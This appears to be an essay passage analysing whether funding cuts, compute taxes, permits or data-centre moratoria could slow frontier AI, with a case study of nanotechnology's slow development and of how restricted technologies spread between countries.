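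University ideas reach companies at very different speeds. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of modern reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, with public money, and it took about 30 years to become important to leading AI companies. But researchers connected to the University of Montreal introduced the attention mechanism for translation in 2014, and Google built the transformer around it only three years later. FlashAttention, a method for making transformers faster, came from a group at Stanford and also spread within a few years. A badly timed funding cut could therefore delay a useful idea soon after the cut took effect. The length of the delay would depend on how soon someone at a company had the same idea.

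Public funders in other countries can also support research that one government has cut. Babina and colleagues mention that DARPA cut its funding for university computer science to $123 million in 2004, from $214 million, partly because companies were spending more. The same year, a Canadian research institute began supporting a small group led by Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to AlexNet. That group's funding mattered more to the later AI boom than the total amount of American funding.

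A deliberate ban on federal funding for AI research would face the same problem. Bush's policy affected stem cell research because many American universities depended on federal money and needed years to replace it. Frontier AI developers would continue with their own money, but universities, which do much of the independent research on how AI models fail, would need other funders. Charities and companies would pay for some of that work, but unless they replaced nearly all of the lost funding, the ban would slow safety research more than the development of new models.

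## Limits on private investment and computing power

Companies, not governments, pay for frontier AI. In 2026 Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). By comparison, the US government's entire research budget, including medicine and weapons, is roughly $200 billion a year.

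Some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon's chief executive said most of its spending would go to AI. Many of the new chips will serve customers instead of training models. Even if only a tenth of the total paid for AI research, that would be more than 80 times what NSF spent on AI in 2025. To slow frontier AI through funding, a government would have to discourage private investors or make computing more expensive or harder to get.

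Investors matter more than they did a few years ago, when the largest companies could pay for data centres out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* says this was the first such shortfall since 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

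So far the companies have hardly reacted. Alphabet kept its spending plan in October, and its shares then lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta broadly kept theirs too. Still, a long fall in share prices would probably cut AI spending by more than any tax Congress is likely to pass soon.

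### What happens when research costs more

Economists measure how research responds to its cost with an elasticity, the percentage by which research falls when its cost rises by 1 per cent. Most estimates come from tax credits, which make research cheaper. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen studied nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. They found that a 10 per cent fall in cost raised research by just over 1 per cent in the short run and just under 10 per cent in the long run, which correspond to elasticities of about 0.1 and 1. In a 2019 review, Bloom, Van Reenen and Heidi Williams concluded that the long-run elasticity was at least 1.

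With an elasticity of 1, a 20 per cent increase in cost reduces research by about 17 per cent, because 1/1.2 is 0.83. If the affected country did half the world's research and nobody elsewhere filled the gap, the technology in the earlier ten-year example would arrive about five months later. If effort were doubling every year, the delay would be about six weeks. With the short-run elasticity of 0.1, research would fall by less than 2 per cent and the delay would be under three weeks even with constant effort.

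Some of the lost research would move elsewhere. Daniel Wilson found in 2009 that American states' tax credits raised research inside the state, with a long-run elasticity of around 2.5, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states. A state that taxed AI research would probably lose research, nearly all of it to other states.

The effects of small tax changes may not predict how companies behave when they are racing each other. Theory doesn't clearly support the usual worry that they will pay anything to stay ahead. Suppose that two companies compete for a prize worth $400 billion, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of the computing they buy between them. Each does best by spending $100 billion, whatever computing costs. If a tax raises the price by 20 per cent for both, each buys 17 per cent less and neither gains an advantage. If only one is taxed, the other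 also buys about 1 per cent less, because it has a weaker rival to beat.

The supply of chips is a better reason to doubt the estimates. Chip factories take years to build, so a tax might hardly change how many chips reach developers in the next year or two. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs in its 2025 fiscal year, so it could cut prices to keep selling all the chips it can get made. If it did, the tax would come out of Nvidia's profits.

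Companies' behavior in 2026 also suggests a low elasticity. Meta raised its spending plan in April, partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Total spending rises with price only if buyers cut their purchases by proportionally less than the price rises. Microsoft reduced its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Follow the CAPEX*. None of this shows what a very large tax would do. Such a tax might persuade investors to stop lending, and spending could then fall much further than any of these elasticities imply.

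### Compute and algorithms

Developers improve AI by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. If both trends hold, the growth in compute accounts for a little under 60 per cent of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

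Newer research gives compute a larger role. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and added gains reported in other papers, but could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the amount of compute, so developers would have gained far less from the switch if compute had not increased so much.

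In *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in performance. This estimate may be somewhat too high, since the companies with the most chips can also hire the best researchers. Away from the frontier, algorithms mattered much more, and one company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

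Progress in algorithms also depends on compute because researchers have to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and only a small part on the final training of models it released. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, but scarcity also gives its researchers a reason to use them efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed DeepSeek towards the efficient methods that made it famous. This is plausible, but DeepSeek might have made even more progress with more chips.

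The table shows what would happen if a restriction made compute double every eleven months instead of about every five and a half.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Time needed for three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (no restriction) | 3-fold | 3 years |
| 2.1-fold | 3-fold (algorithms unaffected) | 4.2 years |
| 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold (algorithms slow equally) | 6 years |
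| 2.1-fold | 9-fold (AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress) | 2.6 years |

A tax that raises the price of computing once has a much smaller effect than slower growth in chip purchases. If companies buy 17 per cent fewer chips than they otherwise would, but their purchases keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they are only about six weeks behind. A restriction has to keep tightening to cause a delay of years.

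In *Forecasting AI Time Horizons Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress, measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they predicted that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than the existing trend implied. They assumed that algorithms improve only as fast as growing compute allows, and that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute.

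That assumption now looks less safe. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although the company relied on ratings by its own models. METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic also casts doubt on the assumption. Google DeepMind, however, reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company attributed an unusually good new model to more compute and investment. But The News International reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

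AI systems that do research also run on chips, so limits on compute would restrict them too. In another 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for missing compute. They found that researchers could do so easily or hardly at all, depending on which of two reasonable sets of assumptions was used. The outcome in the last row of the table is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

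### Taxes and permits

American tax law currently encourages AI investment. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A higher tax on profits would therefore not affect them directly, but taxes on computing, electricity or revenue would.

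Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January, has drafted a tax on the revenue of data centres. In August he suggested a rate in the low single digits (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026), but the later draft leaves the rate open. The draft would also deny data centres several tax breaks, including the research credit (Akin, *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10 per cent.

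If data centres passed on the full cost of a 10 per cent revenue tax, computing would cost about 11 per cent more. For a developer that spends two thirds of its research budget on computing, research would cost about 7 per cent more. With an elasticity of 1, that would put the developer two or three weeks behind. A company that trains models in its own data centres might avoid the tax altogether, unless the law set a price for the computing it supplies to itself.

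Senator Mark Warner's bill would only end bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. The company would still deduct the same amount, but later. With a 21 per cent tax rate, 8 per cent interest and deductions spread evenly over five years, the delay would make a server about 3 per cent more expensive. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson oppose the bill but estimate that it would raise only $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of what the four largest spenders plan for 2026.

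Another bill would tax the tokens that models process, to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A tax on tokens sold to customers might do little to slow research. It would reduce developers' income, but it would also give them more reason to use their chips to train the next model instead of serving customers.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia appears to have the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It warns that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes. It also notes that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*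 (2026) expects any new tax to pass as part of a larger bill, if at all.

Tradable permits would limit the quantity of computing and let the market set the price. Bornstein and Bedi want to adapt governments' carbon trading systems so that companies that run AI efficiently could sell spare permits to those that don't. The effect depends on how the government hands out permits. If each company gets permits for, say, 90 per cent of its past use, total computing falls. If each gets a fixed allowance per unit of output, a method many carbon systems use to stop factories from moving abroad, total computing can keep growing as long as efficiency improves.

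Bornstein and Bedi's plan, still an academic proposal, is meant to cut emissions and help smaller developers compete, not to slow AI. A system that rewarded efficiency without a firm cap could speed AI up, because developers would put more effort into algorithms that do more with each chip.

### Data centre moratoria

Governments and voters have gone further in restricting data centres than in taxing them, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for up to a year for data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that the bill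 was on its way to the governor by early December. New York was the first state with such a pause, but it had only six data centres in planning in February, on top of 148 existing ones, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Many of the measures set a cap of 25 megawatts, far below what a large AI site needs, and several Ohio towns approved complete bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Developers can usually build in another town. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* predicts that existing sites will become more valuable, which would help the companies that already own the most computing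 power.

A national moratorium would be far more serious. Heffernan, who strongly opposes the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, writes in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* that it would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and power bills. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause training of, and changes to, any AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023. Some Republicans also want to stop construction. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium in November.

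If a moratorium stopped the growth of training compute everywhere for a year while algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, developers would lose about seven months of progress, by Epoch AI's figures. A company could recover about three of those months by doubling its training compute with chips taken from customers, but it would lose income. Representative Ted Lieu warns that companies could also build abroad. Lieu is the favourite to lead a proposed House committee on AI, so even the new majority is divided on a moratorium.

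### When slower AI is worth the cost

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly industries should adopt a new technology, such as AI, that is valuable but might turn out to be harmful. They assume that an industry cannot easily go back after adopting it. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as it learns more about the danger, and that companies adopt it too quickly if they do not pay for all the harm they cause.

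Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can justify slower adoption, if damage grows along with productivity. Suppose that using AI this year would bring benefits worth $100 billion, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous and would lock in damage of $1,500 billion. Waiting a year to find out costs $100 billion and saves $75 billion on average, so it is not worthwhile. If the technology grows faster, so that both its later benefits and the possible damage double, waiting still costs $100 billion but saves $150 billion on average, so it becomes worthwhile.

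The argument works only if people learn about the danger while they wait, and Amodei doubts they could have done so in 2023. Also, the model is about the use of AI in the economy, which a government can restrict without limiting research.

Charles Jones deals with extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He assumes that AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long society should go on before it stops. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best stopping time is

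T = 1/δ − u/g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g the growth rate, and u the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about six times a year's consumption. The answer is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Society would become about 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, in a standard version of the model, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which assumption is better, so the model cannot settle how much risk to take. It does show that even very fast growth may not justify much of it.

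In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than annual US output per person. By this reasoning, a delay could cost a year's output and still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

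The case for speed is strongest if AI can save lives as well as raise incomes. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also greatly reduce deaths from ordinary causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that nearly everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine, so even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking for their sake. He would often favour moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

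About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. If AI would eventually halve the death rate, a year's delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. Someone who counts only people alive today would find the delay worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A six-week delay, like the one from a 20 per cent rise in the price of computing, would need to reduce that chance by about 0.04 points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

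## Why nanotechnology developed slowly

Nanotechnology has delivered much less than its early promoters expected, and critics have blamed both patents and the US government's funding choices. If either explanation is right, the field shows how much patents or funding choices can delay a technology even when nobody intends them to.

Drexler set the highest expectations in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His assembler would build an object by bringing reactive molecules to chosen spots on it, where they would bond. Even at a million steps a second, one assembler would need about two days to build a cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which contains roughly 176 billion atoms. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers to build copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

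Officials and investors expected less exotic products but large sales. Tullis, in *Application of the Government License Defense to Federally Funded Nanotechnology Research*, reports forecasts from 2004 of a $1 trillion market by 2010 and more than $2 trillion by 2015. Whether these forecasts came true depends on how sales are counted. According to Ouellette (2015), in *Economic Growth and Breakthrough Innovations*, one consultancy put sales at $731 billion in 2012, while another put them at $22.9 billion in 2013. The first counted the full price of every final product that contained some new nanotechnology, so a car with a nanoscale coating would be counted at the price of the whole car.

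### What exists in 2026

Most commercial nanotechnology still consists of improved materials, such as the carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick) that manufacturers now add to battery electrodes. The most valuable nanoscale products are computer chips, but chip makers shrank them mainly by improving the optical methods they already used, without placing atoms one by one.

Researchers can also build precise structures from DNA and protein. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a long strand of viral DNA into flat shapes by adding about 200 short strands that pinned distant parts of it together. Other groups have since made DNA boxes with lids and arms that turn on command. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. The designer chooses the sequence, and the molecules then assemble themselves in water.

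Scanning probes come closer to Drexler's idea of putting each atom exactly where it is wanted. IBM researchers in Zurich developed the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981. It moves a very fine tip across a surface and measures the tiny current between them. In 1989 IBM's Don Eigler used one to arrange xenon atoms into the company's initials. A newer technique starts with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen. The tip knocks a few hydrogen atoms off at a chosen spot, phosphine gas sticks to the exposed silicon, and heat fixes a phosphorus atom in place. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing builds experimental quantum processors this way.

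No one has yet made a business out of anything closer to an assembler. James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to build one, but it went on to sell nanotube composites. A successor, Zyvex Labs, sells equipment for removing hydrogen from silicon. CBN Nano Technologies in Canada is still working on mechanosynthesis, the basic operation of an assembler, in which positioned tools form chemical bonds.

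Chemists have built something similar on a very small scale. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a track, picked up three amino acids in order and joined them together. Each amino acid took about 12 hours to add, whereas a ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, can add about 20 a second.

### Patents on the building blocks

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own patents on inventions they made with federal money. Nanotechnology was one of the first large fields to develop under that law. In *Patenting nanotechnology*, Lemley warned in 2005 that it was nearly the first new field in almost a century whose basic ideas were patented from the start. Universities owned a surprisingly large share of the patents, and a single patent could matter in several industries. More than 3,700 American nanotechnology patents appeared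 between 2001 and 2003, when the field had very few products.

Older fields had mostly escaped patent restrictions by accident. John Atanasoff and his university considered patenting his early electronic computer but never did. Courts did not allow software patents in the 1960s and 1970s, and biologists worked out the structure of DNA when universities disapproved of patenting. Legal disputes over who had invented the laser went on so long that the industry developed before anyone could enforce the patents.

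IPBiz's *Comments on Lemley's Patenting Nanotechnology* (2005) objected that the Wright brothers had patented the control of aircraft and Bell had patented the transistor. Neither example weakens Lemley's argument much. The Wrights got their patent in 1906, almost a century earlier, and an antitrust settlement required Bell to license the transistor.

Others thought that a patent thicket, in which one product needs licences from many owners, had already formed. In *The Problem of Patent Thickets in Convergent Technologies*, Clarkson and DeKorte (2006) used network analysis to map densely overlapping nanotechnology patents, and discussed pools through which owners could license their patents together. Tullis wanted to let researchers, in some cases, use patents from federally funded work without the owner's permission, because universities and companies were offering few non-exclusive licences.

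The materials engineer Joshua Pearce argued in 2013 that the patent thicket was holding the field back and that researchers should share their designs as open-source programmers do. Mapping Ignorance's *Nanotechnology* summarises his case, including the complaint that taxpayers pay for the research and then pay again to use it. It adds that IBM and NEC owned the key patents on making nanotubes, and that inventors tried to avoid them by calling nanotubes "nanocylinders" or "rolled graphene". Renaming nanotubes does not avoid a patent that covers the material itself, but it makes the inventors' own patents harder to find.

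A map of overlapping patents cannot show that anyone gave up a product because of them. Later researchers mostly doubted that this had happened. *The nanotechnology patent thicket revisited* (2018) also used network analysis and found no thicket in Europe, although its results for the United States were different. If American patents had been the main obstacle, European companies should have pulled ahead, at least in their home markets. They do not seem to have done so, though a company that hopes to sell worldwide cannot ignore American patents.

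Morris (2016), in *The Irrelevance of Nanotechnology Patents*, argued that university patents seldom mattered. She blamed nanotechnology's slow development on the difficulty of the science, know-how that is hard to write down, and too little investment between discovery and finished product. Ouellette also found little evidence of a patent thicket, but she noted that the market might still have been too young for one to cause trouble.

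### Disputes that did stop products

A few disputes did stop or delay products. Nanosys, an American company with many patents on quantum dots (tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size), sued the British company Nanoco. *Broad Concerns about Nanotechnology Patents* (Jost and Cottier, 2012) reports that Nanoco settled in 2009 by ending its American quantum-dot business. Nanoco survived, and in 2023 Samsung paid it $150 million to settle a lawsuit over Nanoco's own quantum-dot patents. Evident Technologies, another quantum-dot company, went bankrupt after patent and trademark disputes, then reached an agreement with the patent owner and resumed business.

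The most damaging dispute was over a flat-screen television planned by Canon and Toshiba, in which every pixel had its own tiny source of electrons. Canon had licensed patents for it from Nano-Proprietary, a Texan company that sued in 2005, arguing that the licence did not cover the joint venture. Canon bought out Toshiba and postponed the launch. In 2008 an appeals court let Canon keep its licence, but liquid-crystal televisions had become much cheaper by then, and Canon gave up on the product in 2010. The lawsuit may have ruined the screen's only chance of success, although it would have had to compete with cheap liquid-crystal televisions anyway.

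Nano-Proprietary bought the exclusive right to license a German inventor's patents on nanotube displays, but could not find a single company that wanted a licence. If nobody would pay to use these patents, they cannot have blocked much work on the displays.

Other owners made deals. After Elan won $55 million from the maker of the cancer drug Abraxane, the parties settled for $78 million, and patients continued to get the drug. Escoffier (2009), in *Nanotechnology under the Magnifying Lens from a European and U.S. Perspective*, expected that a licensing agreement between the nanotube makers Hyperion and Showa Denko would speed up nanotube sales.

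No patent dispute has held up molecular assemblers. Jost and Cottier describe a 2010 US patent on a molecular tool for building diamond. They suspect it may never have a commercial use or lead to a lawsuit, and that it may have done more to attract publicity than to advance the technology.

Patents may even have helped researchers slightly by spreading knowledge. Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers, mostly in the United States, and found that 64 per cent had read patents. Of those who read them for scientific reasons, 60 per cent found useful technical information. Some said patents described laboratory methods missing from published papers. But 62 per cent of the readers thought the patents did not explain enough for a researcher to recreate the invention, and others complained that the information was old or had already appeared in journals.

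Without patents, universities would probably still have published most of their results. Companies might have kept more of theirs secret, especially manufacturing methods.

### Where the money went

Bill Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It coordinates the nanotechnology work of about 20 federal departments and agencies rather than acting as a single fund. The initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026. This money has paid for basic research, product development, training, safety studies, and clean rooms and microscopes that outside researchers can use. Between 2001 and 2010, the National Science Foundation alone made 1,142 grants for work on carbon nanotubes, worth about $386 million.

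Nanotechnology as a whole did not lack money. More than 60 countries started national programmes between 2001 and 2004. By 2012 governments were spending $7.9 billion a year on nanotechnology and companies $10 billion, according to Ouellette. Venture capitalists invested only $580 million, which fits Morris's point about the gap between discovery and product.

American funding for nanotechnology may now be falling. The White House requested a record $2.2 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative for 2025, according to the initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*, but only $1.45 billion for 2026. Actual spending may fall less, because Congress has so far rejected the deepest cuts to science budgets. A 2025 review by the National Academies recommended turning the initiative into a "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" focused on renewing shared equipment. The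 government is still considering the recommendation, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

### Drexler, Smalley and the 2003 law

Very little of this money went to assemblers. In 2003 Congress wrote the initiative into law and authorised $3.7 billion for 2005 to 2008. The House had wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law ordered a study of molecular self-assembly instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do in DNA structures, so the change left out assemblers, Drexler's central idea. His supporters blamed industry lobbyists, who feared that talk of self-copying machines would turn the public against nanotechnology.

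Drexler's best-known scientific critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. In 2001 Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible because a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

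Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules to react through ordinary chemistry, and that ribosomes showed molecular machines could build to specification. Smalley answered in a published exchange in December 2003 that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where nobody could make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead, and accused him of frightening children with stories of runaway machines.

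Smalley's first argument was the weaker one. In 1999 two Cornell researchers had already used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond them together, without extra fingers. His question about chemistry was much better, because Drexler had detailed calculations for reactions in a vacuum but no experiments to show that a machine could carry out thousands of them in a row. Jost and Cottier later made the related objection that Drexler's comparisons with mechanical engineering are misleading, because molecules already assemble themselves through chemical reactions.

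In 2006, the National Research Council published the study that Congress had ordered, as part of a wider review of the initiative. Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions assemblers could perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, but it did not call them impossible. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. Assembler researchers had few demonstrations to offer and would have needed money to produce more.

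Some small grants followed. In 2008 DARPA and the state of Texas gave a group led by Zyvex about $10 million for atomically precise manufacturing, less than 1 per cent of what the initiative's agencies spent on nanotechnology that year. A British research council gave Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham about $3 million over five years to test proposals for building diamond with a scanning probe. The group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pushing them with the probe's tip, but it did not build diamond.

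### Patents, money or hard science

If patents had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up as they expired. This happened with 3D printers that build objects from melted plastic, where cheap desktop machines appeared within a few years of the key patent expiring in 2009. Nearly all the nanotechnology patents that Lemley counted have now expired, as did IBM's basic patents on its two scanning probe microscopes about 20 years ago, but no similar rush has followed. Nanotube sales have grown, but largely because makers of electric cars needed better batteries. Chips are even stronger evidence that patents were not the main obstacle, since their features shrank to the nanoscale on schedule in an industry full of patents.

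Graphene, a single flat sheet of carbon atoms, helps separate the other two explanations. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov reported in 2004 that they had peeled it off graphite with sticky tape. Geim's group showed little interest in patents, and in 2013 the European Union launched a €1 billion research programme. Yet Ouellette cites a 2015 review that found manufacturers still needed better ways to mass-produce graphene. Graphene therefore developed slowly even with plenty of money and no patent on the original discovery. This test is imperfect because other organisations had filed more than 8,000 patent applications on the material by early 2013.

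The best explanation for the slow progress of nanomaterials is therefore that the science was hard and yielded no early product. This pattern is fairly common. *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (Schmoch and Thielmann, 2012) discusses nanotechnology as a possible case of a "double boom", in which early excitement fades years before the market takes off.

Lack of money is a more serious explanation for the slow progress on assemblers. Suppose that research on them received $2 million a year but could have received 1 per cent of the initiative's average budget, about $18 million. If progress varies with the square root of effort, as in the earlier examples, the research would have gone three times as fast, and work that took 25 years would have taken a little over eight. But this assumes that researchers knew which experiments to do with the extra money, and the Nottingham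 results suggest that even the first steps were very difficult.

Other governments did not take up the work either. Japan spent $1.3 billion on nanotechnology in 2012 and Russia nearly $1 billion, but neither is known to have started a large assembler programme. Perhaps their scientists independently judged the idea too difficult, or perhaps Smalley's reputation discouraged them too. Almost no one replaced the missing research, even though it was not banned. By contrast, many scientists and donors wanted stem cell research to continue.

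A funder could test these explanations by choosing a measurable step, such as adding ten carbon atoms to a diamond surface in a set pattern, and giving steady funding to randomly chosen qualified groups. If the funded groups soon got much further than the others, money was the main constraint, but if they all got stuck at the same point, the main constraint was scientific. To test the effect of patents, researchers could track licence requests and count how many projects ended after a refusal.

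### AI and molecular design

AI has already removed one obstacle on the route Drexler first proposed. In a 1981 paper, he suggested designing proteins that would fold into useful machine parts, which nobody could do at the time. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well, and RFdiffusion, which Baker's laboratory released in 2023, designs new ones to specification. But proteins are soft and mostly work in water, so researchers would still need a way to get from protein machines to ones that build stiff materials such as diamond.

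AI can also help with scanning probes. It makes simulations of chemical reactions much faster, so researchers can reject bad tool designs before they build them. In 2020 a German team reported software that had learned by trial and error to lift single molecules off a surface with a probe. Such software is useful because the work is slow and delicate, and a tip can change shape without warning during an experiment.

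How much AI would speed up nanotechnology depends on how much of the work is design. If design takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55 per cent as long. Even instant design would only halve the time, unless laboratories also automated their experiments. If AI made design cheaper, funding cuts would slow the field less, because a small group could do calculations that once required a large programme. The group would still need clean rooms, microscopes and people who know how to use them, and governments pay for much of that equipment.

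## How fast restricted technologies reach other countries

A restriction in one country delays a technology worldwide only if other countries cannot soon do the same work. The history of invention suggests that they can. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once its ingredients exist. Lemley, who warned about nanotechnology patents, reviewed the most famous inventions in 2012 and found that nearly all of them had several inventors working on the same idea at about the same time. The exceptions were often accidents, such as penicillin.

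How much time a restriction gains depends partly on how long others would take to make the same discovery independently. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 cases in which more than one person had made the same discovery independently. In about a fifth of them, the discoverers were within a year of each other, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart. Such lists leave out inventions that nobody made twice, and some of the pairs were not quite the same invention. The discoverers could also mostly read each other's earlier work, so the lists are weaker evidence about a country cut off from the leading researchers.

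In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but three researchers at MIT independently invented essentially the same one in 1977, so the secrecy delayed the rest of the world by about four years.

People who emigrate can also take restricted knowledge with them. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the machines' designs and left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered cotton mill running in Rhode Island, about two decades after the first one in England. Research can also move to places with looser rules, as some stem cell work did.

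### When the follower depends on the leader

Other countries will replace less of the research lost to restrictions if they were relying on the leading country's results. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Suppose a leading country advances ten points a month and a dangerous technology is 100 points away. A rival is 60 points behind and also advances ten points a month. If the rival does all its own research, it will reach the technology in 16 months whatever the leader does. But suppose its own research yields only four points a month, and learning from the leader closes a tenth of the gap each month, which is six points at first. If the leader halts, the rival has less to learn as it gets closer. It catches up in about nine months and then continues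 at four points a month.

| Rival | Delay if the leader halts | Delay if the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Does all its own research | 6 months | 6 months |
| Gets most of its progress from the leader | About 24 months | 10 months |

A leader that only halves its speed is never overtaken by the dependent rival, because five points a month is still more than four.

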